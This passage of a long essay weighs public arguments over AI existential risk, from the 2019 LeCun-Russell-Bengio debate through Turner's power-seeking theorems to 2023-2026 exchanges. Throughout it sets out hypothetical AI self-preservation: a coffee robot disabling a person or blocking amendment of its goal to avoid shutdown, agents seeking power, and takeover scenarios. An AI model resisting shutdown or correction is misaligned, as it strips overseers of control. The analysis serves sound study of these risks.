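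LeCun's third answer was that competent designers would include a way to amend the objective when a machine behaved badly. He pointed out that societies use education and laws to correct people, and thought machines would be much easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. This denies P4. But a machine with a fixed goal has the same reason to prevent an amendment as to prevent a shutdown. If there is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch the robot from coffee to tea, it again faces a choice between 0.9 and 1. Thorstad, a critic of the risk argument, offers some support for this in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The paper cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that preserving one's current goals is among the few aims that agents would tend to pursue even if we assume very little about their designers.

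Bengio raised a similar worry, that future systems might be clever enough to defeat our attempts to set their objectives. LeCun said we could then build equally powerful systems to set the objectives for us. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces something, such as images, and the other judges it. Bengio, who knew these networks well, was not reassured. He replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a judge that never changes ends up producing the same thing over and over. He thought the idea needed a lot more research, but said this did not frighten him.

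By the end LeCun had narrowed the disagreement considerably. He suggested they could all accept that incentives have unforeseen effects and that objectives must therefore be updatable. The remaining disagreement was over the risk that someone would accidentally build a system powerful enough to threaten everyone, with a bad objective that nobody could modify.

LeCun also argued that even the most intelligent machine is limited by physics and vulnerable to attack, just as a virus can kill a person far more intelligent than itself. This also contradicts P4, since it means people could stop a machine after everything else had failed. It is a good answer for a machine that sits in one building and has not planned for an attack. In his article, Russell replied to the general idea that we can always just switch the machine off. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that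 too, and that saying we can "just" do it is like saying we can beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. His reply assumes a machine much better than people at this particular contest, and LeCun may well be right about a less capable one.

LeCun's last answer was that a second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. This too denies P4, but he gave no evidence for "always". Stopping a superintelligent opponent is also a broader job than playing Go, because the defender has to cope with anything the opponent might try. Somebody would also have to build the defender in advance and make sure its own objective was right.

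Zador had separately proposed well-armed "protector robots". Russell called that sort of solution "frankly terrifying" and said the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. He didn't explain why he found it terrifying, but Bengio guessed he meant that defensive robots might leave us worse off, since they would be armed and could go wrong in the same way as the machines they guarded against. LeCun answered that his machines would be more like police than soldiers and would have authority only over other AI systems.

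### Zador's objection and Bengio's concern

Zador disputed that disabling the person was the best plan. He argued that attacking people is dangerous because they may retaliate. To add this risk to the example, suppose an attack carries a 0.2 chance that someone destroys the robot before it gets the coffee. Attacking is then worth 0.8 and leaving the person alone is still worth 0.9, so the robot does not attack, even without any penalty in its objective.

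Russell replied with some sarcasm that Zador was denying that 2 + 2 = 4 on the grounds that one of the 2s might have been a 3. Disabling the person was optimal in the example as Russell had defined it. Zador said a better comparison was finding two numbers that add up to 4. The killer robot, he said, was like choosing 642 and −638, which is a solution but not a likely one.

Russell was right about his own example, but it left out retaliation, which Zador correctly said matters in the real world. Retaliation, though, deters only a robot that expects to suffer from it. If the robot became capable enough to cut that risk from 0.2 to 0.05, attacking would be worth 0.95 and the robot would attack. Zador also said that an all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch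 off is one of the things he was trying to prevent. P3 requires only that the machine avoid shutdown, which it can do without hurting anyone.

Bengio tried to sum up the discussion fairly. He thought it came down to whether people could solve the problem of machines whose values differ from ours. He thought it reasonable to expect that they would, though nobody could be sure. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success and Russell was not. Bengio made that figure up to illustrate the point. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected eight million deaths, so two people could agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) ended by asking how much effort a problem deserves if "by many expert estimates" it has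 almost no chance of occurring, but did not name any of the experts.

Bengio closed with a concern about LeCun's confidence in amending objectives. When only weak humans were involved, he wrote, badly chosen laws or incentives did limited, local damage. More powerful organisations and machines can exploit gaps in the rules more easily, so each mistake does more damage and leaves less time and warning to correct it. Facebook had years to notice that clicks were a bad objective, but Bengio's point was that we may not always have that long. He also worried that people might deliberately release dangerous AI, most likely out of greed for power, which LeCun's answers about careful designers would not prevent.

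### Turner's theorem

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists when the debate began. He later complained that both sides were confused. He thought they should have specified a model of the environment and a range of possible goals for the agent, then asked how likely power-seeking was to be optimal, or to result from training. This criticism is a little unfair to Russell, who did state a model. But Russell's model had only one goal, and LeCun's objection was that nobody would choose that goal.

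Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supplied a formal statement and cited the Facebook debate among the discussions they hoped to clarify. They keep the environment fixed and vary the rewards. The agent moves between states, each of which gives it some reward, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state s as

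POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is one possible way of assigning rewards to states, and V*(s) is the most reward that an agent starting in s could collect under it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

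Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in a single state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. An agent with more options therefore has more power, whatever it turns out to want.

The result about shutdown comes from counting. Suppose an agent can settle in a shutdown state or in one of two other places, and these have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. With a thousand other places, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one case in 1,001. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for much more complicated environments, including Pac-Man.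 If a ghost catches the player, the game is over, whereas a player who survives has thousands of other possible futures. So most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to stay alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own scoring.

The theorem supports a weaker form of P3 than Russell's. He had told *Vanity Fair* that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" would have a reason to preserve itself, but in two of the six orders above, the agent does best by shutting down.

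Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They noted that the policies AI systems learn are rarely optimal, and wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also acknowledged that, although choosing good rewards may be hard, designers usually try to do so. LeCun made the same point, and it is one of Thorstad's main objections to the theorem. Thorstad argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, and that we can conclude at most from a count of all possible rewards that designers should use some judgement.

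Thorstad has a cleverer objection to the counting itself. In it, a large network of harmless states called Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state. The agent does things like counting sheep there and can never leave. If Dreamland contains 98 states and the agent could instead settle in either of two others, the best of the hundred is in Dreamland 98% of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents would enter and stay. You might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad is sympathetic to that reply, but accepting it means giving up the state-counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

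He adds that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. An agent might keep its options open to save the whales, for example. Both objections weaken the theorem as support for the risk argument. They weaken Russell's coffee robot example less, because Russell specified the robot's goal and did not need to count anything.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner at first drew strong conclusions from his work, writing in his doctoral thesis (Turner, 2022) that because most possible goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results to agents that are not optimal.

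He later sharply criticized how people used his theorems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Turner (2024) argued that it is a mistake to assume a trained system will pursue reward. In training, the reward controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. Whether the finished network pursues reward, or anything else, depends on what it learned. An optimal policy for a reward may therefore be a poor guide to what training with that reward produces.

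Turner also rejected the inference that if most possible systems behave a certain way, training will probably produce one that does. His example was a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the hundred million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the other problems wrong, so someone counting functions would have expected the network to fail, but it learned to add. He described his own two papers as irrelevant counting arguments and regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on them.

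In 2019, LeCun had come close to making Turner's point about reward. He complained that without a visible path to intelligent, autonomous machines they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell wrote that the issue was what would happen if developers kept to the same general plan and made their systems more capable. LeCun replied that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. He said developers trained systems in advance to optimise an objective, and the systems then carried out their tasks without reference to it, so they had no way to depart from what they had learned. This was a good technical reason to doubt that the coffee robot resembled the AI of the day, though Russell was asking about later systems.

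Turner's criticism did not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, and he remained worried about people turning language models into agents and instructing them to complete large projects. An instruction can supply a goal that training did not. In April 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine (*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI*, 2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it needs to survive to achieve the goals we gave it. He had been discussing a test from which he concluded that chatbots "want to survive like we do", but the chatbot in that test had been instructed to pursue its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. Under that instruction, the system should treat c as zero, so the test is much closer to Russell's robot than to a chatbot with ordinary instructions.

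## Public exchanges after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring the dispute over AI risk had spread from forums and Facebook threads to newspapers and television. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause for six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Days later Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that six months was far too little, and that he expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions.

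Critics could accuse Yudkowsky of not understanding the technology, but they could hardly accuse Bengio of that. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about AI risk for more than twenty years, but he is self-taught and isn't known for building AI systems. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for the neural-network research behind today's AI.

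### LeCun and Yudkowsky on Twitter

In April 2023 LeCun, who worked for Meta (formerly Facebook), told Yudkowsky on Twitter that his scaremongering was already hurting people. LeCun had heard from a high-school student who became depressed after reading about an AI apocalypse. Yudkowsky answered that LeCun, by working for Facebook, had contributed to a lot of teenage depression himself. Both men may have hurt teenagers, but LeCun was assuming that the danger wasn't real, which was the question they were arguing about.

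LeCun also argued that it was "preposterous" to think intelligent systems would inevitably want to take over, because "they would have to be specifically designed to do so" and we would obviously design them not to. Russell had already answered the claim about specific design in 2019, with the example of a coffee robot that protects itself although nobody designed it to. The claim that we would design systems not to take over is a forecast about designers, and it denies P2. It would be a strong reply if LeCun could show that designers know how to give a system exactly the objectives they want, but he can't show that by saying "obviously".

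LeCun's argument from company law was better. A corporation can do things that no single person can, and societies keep corporations more or less in line through laws, which they amend when something goes wrong. He thought people could manage AI in much the same way. Yudkowsky replied that "humans really scale very poorly", and doubted that all of Meta's employees combined were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every respect. A big company writes far more code than one programmer, but somebody in the company still has to think of its cleverest plan, and the regulators are about as clever as that person. P1 is about systems that would out-think the regulators. Corporations have also got round regulators for years at a time without being smarter than them, so the comparison is less comforting than LeCun intended.

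LeCun also said that a "hard takeoff" was "utterly impossible". In a hard takeoff, an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time, perhaps days, usually by improving itself. If LeCun is right, people would probably see bad behaviour in weaker systems first and have time to correct it, which makes P4 less likely. This counts against Yudkowsky, who takes very fast takeoffs seriously, but none of Carlsmith's premises requires a hard takeoff. Companies could lose control of systems that took ten years to become dangerous, if they noticed the problem late or didn't want to pay to fix it.

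In those same weeks LeCun made one plain appeal to standing. He wrote that becoming a scientist means learning to avoid "deluding yourself into believing false things", and that you learn this by doing a PhD and getting papers through peer review. Yudkowsky's lack of a PhD is a reason to check his work more carefully, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong.

Other builders managed without this. In August 2023 the programmer George Hotz, who had unlocked the first iPhone as a teenager and later founded a driver-assistance company, debated Yudkowsky. Afterwards geohot (2023), in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, wrote that he was glad they had found an empirical point of disagreement. It was about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs might be:

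- both cooperate: 3 each
- both defect: 1 each
- one defects while the other cooperates: 5 for the defector, 0 for the other

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, you get more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AIs would find a way to cooperate. Hotz thinks they wouldn't, and suspects that he and Yudkowsky really disagree about whether advanced AIs will look like formal systems or remain "inscrutable weight matrices". Formal systems might be able to prove to each other that they will cooperate, whereas inscrutable ones would have to guess whether the other will.

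This argument bears on P4, and readers can assess it without knowing who Hotz is. If powerful AIs with different goals can't trust one another, they are less likely to join forces against people, and people may be able to use some of them to restrain the others. The answer is incomplete because a single AI might be dangerous enough by itself, and a fight between several could badly harm people nearby.

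### Andreessen's category error

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He wrote that AI didn't evolve to fight for survival as animals did, and that it is mathematics and code, which people build, own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

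A category error is the mistake of treating something as a kind of thing it isn't. Andreessen's charge fails because the risk argument depends only on what a system does, not on whether it wants things the way living creatures do. A chess program will take an undefended queen without longing for it. Russell's coffee robot was only mathematics, and a comparison of 0.9 with 1 led it to disable the person. Andreessen commits the redescription fallacy by inferring what AI can't do from a simple description of what it is made of. His claim that AI is "controlled by people" would contradict P4 if he showed that it will stay true of systems more capable than people.

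He also asked what testable hypothesis the people worried about AI had, and what evidence would show they were wrong. Those are fair questions whether or not the person asking has technical expertise. Parts of the risk argument can be tested, such as whether training produces goals the designers didn't intend, but nobody can safely test the whole argument.

Andreessen also suggested that some AI builders who warn about their own work are really boasting about its importance, and he advised readers to watch what they do rather than what they say. That suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive warns of extinction while raising money, but it doesn't fit someone like Hinton, who had left Google the month before.

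### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist whom Musk insulted in 2018, also has no technical standing in AI. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he nevertheless described the discussions of people worried about AI as "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, "real AI" and several other fields. He thought they shared a bad habit, "not to mention membership", with the rationalist and effective altruism (EA) movements. Rationalists here are the people around forums such as *LessWrong*, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The bad habit was building long chains of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Michael Shermer made the same complaint about if-thens, and it remains incomplete without an account of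 which assumption is dubious and why.

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who had listed worried AI researchers in 2015, challenged Pinker on Twitter to a public debate, saying that Pinker had done enough calling people "paranoid and preposterous". Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He said he admired Alexander immensely and denied ever calling him names, adding that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most of the doom scenarios, starting with the AI that turns people's bodies into paperclips.

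The distinction is sound, but it answers only part of the complaint. Alexander had also accused Pinker of making or boosting claims that people fear AI because they are male, and that they shouldn't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Those claims are about a group, so Pinker could make them without naming Alexander. Like a list of degrees, they have no bearing on P1 to P4. Pinker's 2023 aside about "membership" was much milder, but it was also about the people rather than their idea.

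Alexander's answer was ruder than Pinker's letter. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and imagined reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watching him squirm. He mentioned Pinker's status as a leading public intellectual only to say that this writing fell short of it. He then addressed Pinker's arguments in order.

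The first concerns P1. Pinker says that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says "we have no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", including just below human level. He also defends treating intelligence as a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g* and Pinker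 himself has written about. Alexander cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and across species. He says AI shows the pattern too, because the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

Alexander has the stronger argument here, though not by as much as he thinks. P1 only requires a system that beats the best people at the tasks that bring power, and being bad at some other task wouldn't make that system safe. Having to do experiments limits how fast a system can learn, but people have the same limit. However, the lack of a reason to expect a ceiling at human level isn't evidence that the ceiling is much higher. One possible reason for a ceiling is that models learn from text written by people. Against this, Alexander mentions that an internal OpenAI model recently solved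 the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and the model couldn't have copied that solution from its training data. His point about correlated skills is weaker, since newer models have more of everything, including training data for most of the skills he lists. He also went through Pinker's earlier forecasts about AI.

Pinker returned to the debate in November with a very long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It begins with the ending of "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones to kill the survivors. Pinker points out that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, which he says makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He then writes that 2027,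 by then about six weeks away, was the authors' most likely year. In the scenario, superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and the deaths come three years later, as the passage Pinker quotes shows, but a reader could easily take 2027 for the year of the extinction.

Pinker calls such probabilities "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins (2026) praises in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The description is largely fair. Nobody has a record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so a bare figure of 25% mostly reflects how worried Alexander is. That is a good reason not to be impressed by the number, but it doesn't make any premise less probable, and a confident estimate close to zero has the same weakness.

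Robbins, who writes the piece as a parody of the novelist Ayn Rand, notices that Pinker and Alexander agree on most of what to do. Both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Robbins thinks they disagree only about the nature of the machine, and asks what Alexander's "smarter" machine is smarter at. Carlsmith had answered that question in 2021 by listing scientific research, strategy and persuasion, and his answer makes the argument about the nature of intelligence less important than Pinker and Alexander made it. Neither Pinker nor Alexander needed technical standing for this debate, because they mainly disputed psychology, which Pinker knows professionally, and what successive models could do, which anyone could check.

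### Two of the three godfathers

Journalists often call Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the "godfathers of AI". In early April 2023 LeCun told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Facebook that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI was going to kill us all "with any significant probability". Aaronson answered that Bengio had just signed the pause letter, and that Hinton had recently called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun had cited his friends to support his own view, and even if he had described their views correctly, his description was soon out of date. Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers. At the end of that month he and Bengio both signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

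Hinton and Bengio also gave their reasons. Hinton explained that identical copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share what they learned by exchanging weights, which people's brains can't do. This supports P1. Bengio's May essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, starts from two hypotheses. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer that could learn as well as a person would overtake people, because of advantages such as memory and communication speed. Bengio then argued that someone could give such a system dangerous goals, deliberately or by mistake. In 2019 he had told LeCun that the problem needed more research but didn't frighten him.

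People who warn about AI risk often invoked the godfathers' names. The forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* introduces LeCun as the only one of the three godfathers not to acknowledge the risks of advanced AI. The post goes on to give LeCun a careful reading and describes him as thoughtful, but its opening comparison is a two-to-one vote among three people. Walton's fifth question is whether other experts agree, and the answer here is no, whichever of the three is quoted.

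The podcast page for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says that "more than 30,000 experts" signed the pause letter. Anyone could sign the letter online, and although many experts did, most of the 30,000 were not experts on AI.

Andrew Doyle cites three insiders to persuade readers not to dismiss the danger as doom-mongering, but their claims differ. Hinton put the odds of human extinction from AI at roughly 10 to 20% within thirty years. Jan Leike, who resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement is better evidence for P4 than Hinton's estimate because he had watched this happen. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic and left in February 2026, declared that "the world is in peril", but the quotation alone doesn't specify the peril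 he meant.

### Ng and LeCun on the proposed pause

*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* records an April 2023 online event at which Andrew Ng and LeCun discussed the pause letter. LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism" and said governments should regulate products, not research. Both thought a pause would do harm by delaying useful applications. They were objecting to one proposed remedy, as Brooks had objected to Musk's, and most of what they said could be true even if all four premises were also true.

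LeCun also said there was "no question in my mind" that machines would match or surpass human intelligence in every domain within the next few decades, so he accepts P1. He rejected the idea that people clever enough to build such machines would fail to give them good objectives, as he had in his reply to Russell. He also said it was too early to discuss how to make them safe, because you can't design seatbelts for a car that doesn't exist. These two answers don't fit together very well, because if nobody knows what the machines will look like, it's hard to be confident that making them safe will be easy.

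Ng's view of safety work had changed since 2015, though he didn't mention it. That year he had said he didn't know how to work productively on making AI safe. In 2023 he pointed out that post-training had already made chatbots much less toxic, said that "doubling down on AI safety" would be more constructive than a pause, and suggested public funding for the research. He also thought something like human-level AI might arrive in another 30 or 50 years, where in 2015 he had talked about hundreds. He still considered it implausible that an AI would escape and outwit billions of people "for decades or maybe centuries or maybe even longer".

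To show how far off human-level AI was, LeCun compared what people and machines need in order to learn. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet nobody had built a car that could drive itself everywhere. A language model trains on about a trillion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day some 22,000 years. The arithmetic is right:

22,000 years × 365 days × 480 minutes ≈ 3.9 billion minutes

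1 trillion words ÷ 3.9 billion minutes ≈ 260 words a minute

That is a normal reading speed. The comparison, like Ng's 2015 remark about translation, shows that language models learn very inefficiently. But a system that learns inefficiently can still end up better than we are, if its makers can afford the training. AlphaGo beat human champions after playing far more games than any of them could in a lifetime. LeCun also argues that a language model's errors accumulate as it writes, but he expected later systems to use a different design.

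Ng's best point was that if something goes wrong, AI is easier to stop than an escaped virus. Some signatories had compared the pause with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for recombinant DNA research. Ng thought those rules were a good idea because no government can recall an escaped virus, whereas a government can order a company to shut down its servers. This denies P4, and it is a good reason when a model runs only on its maker's computers, but not when other people have copied the weights. Only a month earlier, someone had leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, and Meta, LeCun's company, couldn't recall them.

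LeCun added that new technologies become safe by trial and error. The first cars had poor brakes and no seatbelts, and people made them safer as they learned what went wrong. He said the way to handle AI was to release it on a small scale, watch for real harm and correct it. This works as long as the early failures are small and visible, and Bengio had doubted in 2019 that they would be. LeCun was also relying on companies to hold back. In another comment that month he wrote that, at worst, we wouldn't find a way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them". But Ng had said in their talk that asking labs to slow down wasn't practical "in this frankly competitive business environment", and if he was right, companies might deploy the systems even if they weren't safe.

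Near the end, someone in the audience asked how to interpret the disagreement between leading experts, given that Bengio had signed the letter. LeCun called Bengio a very good friend and said he had "slightly different political opinions than mine". He thought Bengio had signed because of those beliefs, particularly a distrust of companies that control technology for profit. LeCun's answer was courteous and may have been partly true, but it addressed Bengio's politics rather than the reasons Bengio had published two days earlier. Bengio had written that nobody, including the people who built the models, could be absolutely certain that such tools would not cause a catastrophe, a claim LeCun could have disputed.

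### Do the models understand, and should they have goals?

In June 2023 Ng recorded a conversation with Hinton about catastrophic risks. Ng had said he wanted to understand how AI could cause human extinction, and had been asking people who thought it might. Afterwards he reported that they agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a rough consensus on the risks, as climate scientists have on climate change, and that AI models understand the world, at least to some degree.

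Many people had told those worried about AI that a language model only predicts words and understands nothing, as though every expert knew this. Ng and Hinton, who have about as much technical standing as anyone, both rejected that claim. Even LeCun told Ng only that the models' understanding was "extremely superficial", not that they had none. Their agreement doesn't show that AI is dangerous, and Ng still thought the risk of extinction was very small. But he and Hinton had started to list the technical questions they could settle, which is more useful than counting the experts on each side.

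In July 2024, Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which sorts the objections by what the objector believes. To people who expect companies to build only well-behaved AI, he answered that nobody yet knows how to make a superhuman system behave as its developers intend, and that companies have often put profit ahead of the public, for example over fossil fuels. To people who think such AI is centuries away, he answered that recent progress makes this far from certain and that laws and treaties take years to prepare. To people who compare the worry to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to act on a tiny probability, he answered that the probabilities here are not tiny. That last reply is only as good as the probability estimates behind it, which Pinker would call moods. The essay's arguments don't depend on Bengio's Turing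 Award.

Bengio has also written that he ignored the danger for so long partly because he wanted to feel good about his own work. This is the same kind of explanation that LeCun gave for Bengio's signature, applied to the other side, and it can't show that the researchers who still disagree with Bengio are wrong.

LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether to give AI goals at all. LeCun wants to build what he calls objective-driven AI, which would predict the results of its possible actions and choose among them by checking those results against objectives written by its designers, including safety rules. Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero in 2025 to build a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own.

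In 2019 LeCun dismissed Russell's robot partly because trained systems did not consult an objective while they worked. The kind of system he now proposes would consult one constantly, as the robot does. He may be able to write rules that make the penalty for resisting shutdown large enough, but he has given up one of his better reasons for thinking the robot irrelevant. Bengio's design removes the robot's motive for resisting, since a system that has no goals loses nothing when someone switches it off. But other people may not leave it that way. A developer can put a good predictor in a loop with tools and ask it which action would best achieve a goal, and plenty of developers would try this because customers want AI that does things for them.

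### Coxon, Marcus and what an insider can know

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post reached tens of millions of people, some of whom attacked Coxon personally. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, reported that people had lied about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, that a thread had called him a Democratic operative without real evidence, and that someone had described him as an entry-level employee. Marcus defended Coxon before saying that he thought Coxon was badly wrong about extinction.

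Coxon's post claimed that people at AI companies believe AI could kill everyone, and that it could. Marcus accepts Coxon's account of what they believe, since Coxon worked with them for about three years, and notes that Evan Hubinger, a current Anthropic employee, confirmed it. On whether AI could kill everyone, Marcus sees less reason to think that people at AI companies have "broad expertise about how the world works beyond their technical expertise". He is especially scathing about their knowledge of war, saying they have none even though they are imagining the biggest war ever.

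This is a sensible use of Walton's second question, which asks whether the source is an expert in the right field. The same question applies separately to two claims in Hubinger's post. He wrote that he personally thinks the chance of AI killing all humans is above 10% within a decade, an estimate that depends on politics, biology and warfare as well as AI. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment is the problem of getting a system to have the goals its makers intended, and Hubinger researches it for a living. So the second claim is strong testimony about P2 and P4, though it attracted much less attention than the 10% estimate.

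Marcus also has a reason separate from the question of expertise. He doesn't deny P1, because he thinks superintelligent machines will presumably exist eventually. But he says that even if they wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that motive and superior intelligence would lead to the death of every human, and that he has never seen anyone who argues for this outcome explain it well. He considers the attempt in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best so far, but weak.

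One answer is that you can be sure AlphaGo will beat you without knowing which moves it will play. That's true, but Go has fixed rules and a single way to win, and killing eight billion people scattered over a planet is much harder than winning a game. Marcus's objection is a serious problem for anyone who predicts extinction by 2030. It is less of a problem for the risk argument, whose conclusion is about catastrophe, because an AI that permanently took control of the world's governments and armies would be catastrophic even if most people survived.

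Josh Marshall soon relied on Marcus's opinion as an authority in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. He agreed that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect the disaster to come, though he added that he lacked Marcus's particular knowledge. He also asked where the insiders got their probabilities, a question that doesn't require such knowledge. Marshall thought some of his fellow critics on the left were too quick to assume that the companies were just trying to scare people. He quoted Marcus's first reaction to Coxon, which was that Coxon exaggerated the timing but gave a "disconcerting (and plausible)" firsthand account of how two leading labs think.

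### From outsiders to "deluded" insiders

Brooks said in 2017 that the people who worried about AI didn't work in it. That description did not fit Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI and by 2026 ran Anthropic, one of the world's most advanced AI companies, which he had co-founded. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed LeCun that autumn, after he had left Meta to start AMI Labs. LeCun said of Amodei, "I think he's completely deluded", and later called him "crazy". He also said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. He called that movement "super toxic" and said paranoia led its followers in AI labs to make bad decisions.

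The accusation had changed from ignorance to delusion, which is closer to illness. LeCun had said in 2023 that a PhD and peer review teach people not to delude themselves. Amodei has a PhD and a long list of publications, so either that training is less reliable than LeCun thought or Amodei's belief needs another explanation. To call Amodei deluded, LeCun would first have to show that the belief is false and rule out the possibility that Amodei has reasons for it.

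LeCun supported the charge by pointing to Amodei's connections. Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded a large EA-aligned philanthropy. Amodei denies being an effective altruist. He may be closer to the movement than he admits, and that would matter if he were asking people to trust his neutrality, but his sister's marriage does not make P2 more or less likely. LeCun also mentioned that people were "having mental issues", and Forlini adds that some staff at AI labs and at Britain's AI Security Institute had reportedly sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm. Anyone who believed this would be distressed, whether or not it was true.

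In the interview, LeCun also said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, and he blamed leaky test environments for that year's incidents with AI agents. The headline of *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun* (Edwards, 2026), a *Fortune* newsletter from the same day, applied the complaint about cybersecurity to Amodei personally. A week earlier, Korman (2026) had argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the labs' "fixation on a coming machine god" was making a mundane danger worse.

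This is the familiar "you don't understand the technology", now aimed at the people who build it. It strengthens the risk argument it is meant to answer. If the companies with the most capable AI don't know how to contain it, their safeguards are less likely to hold, and P4 becomes more likely. It may well be good advice about priorities, since companies should secure their systems, and worrying about the distant future is no excuse for neglecting that.

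People on the other side have dismissed LeCun's views just as easily, by attributing them to self-interest. After his argument with Yudkowsky in 2023, several of Yudkowsky's readers quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to make a man see a point that could cost him his salary. LeCun has since given up that salary, and his opinion hasn't changed. His critics could now make the same accusation about the company he has to promote, but they would do better to ask him how large the penalty has to be before a machine will let someone switch it off.

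## Surveys and interviews on whether AI researchers know the argument

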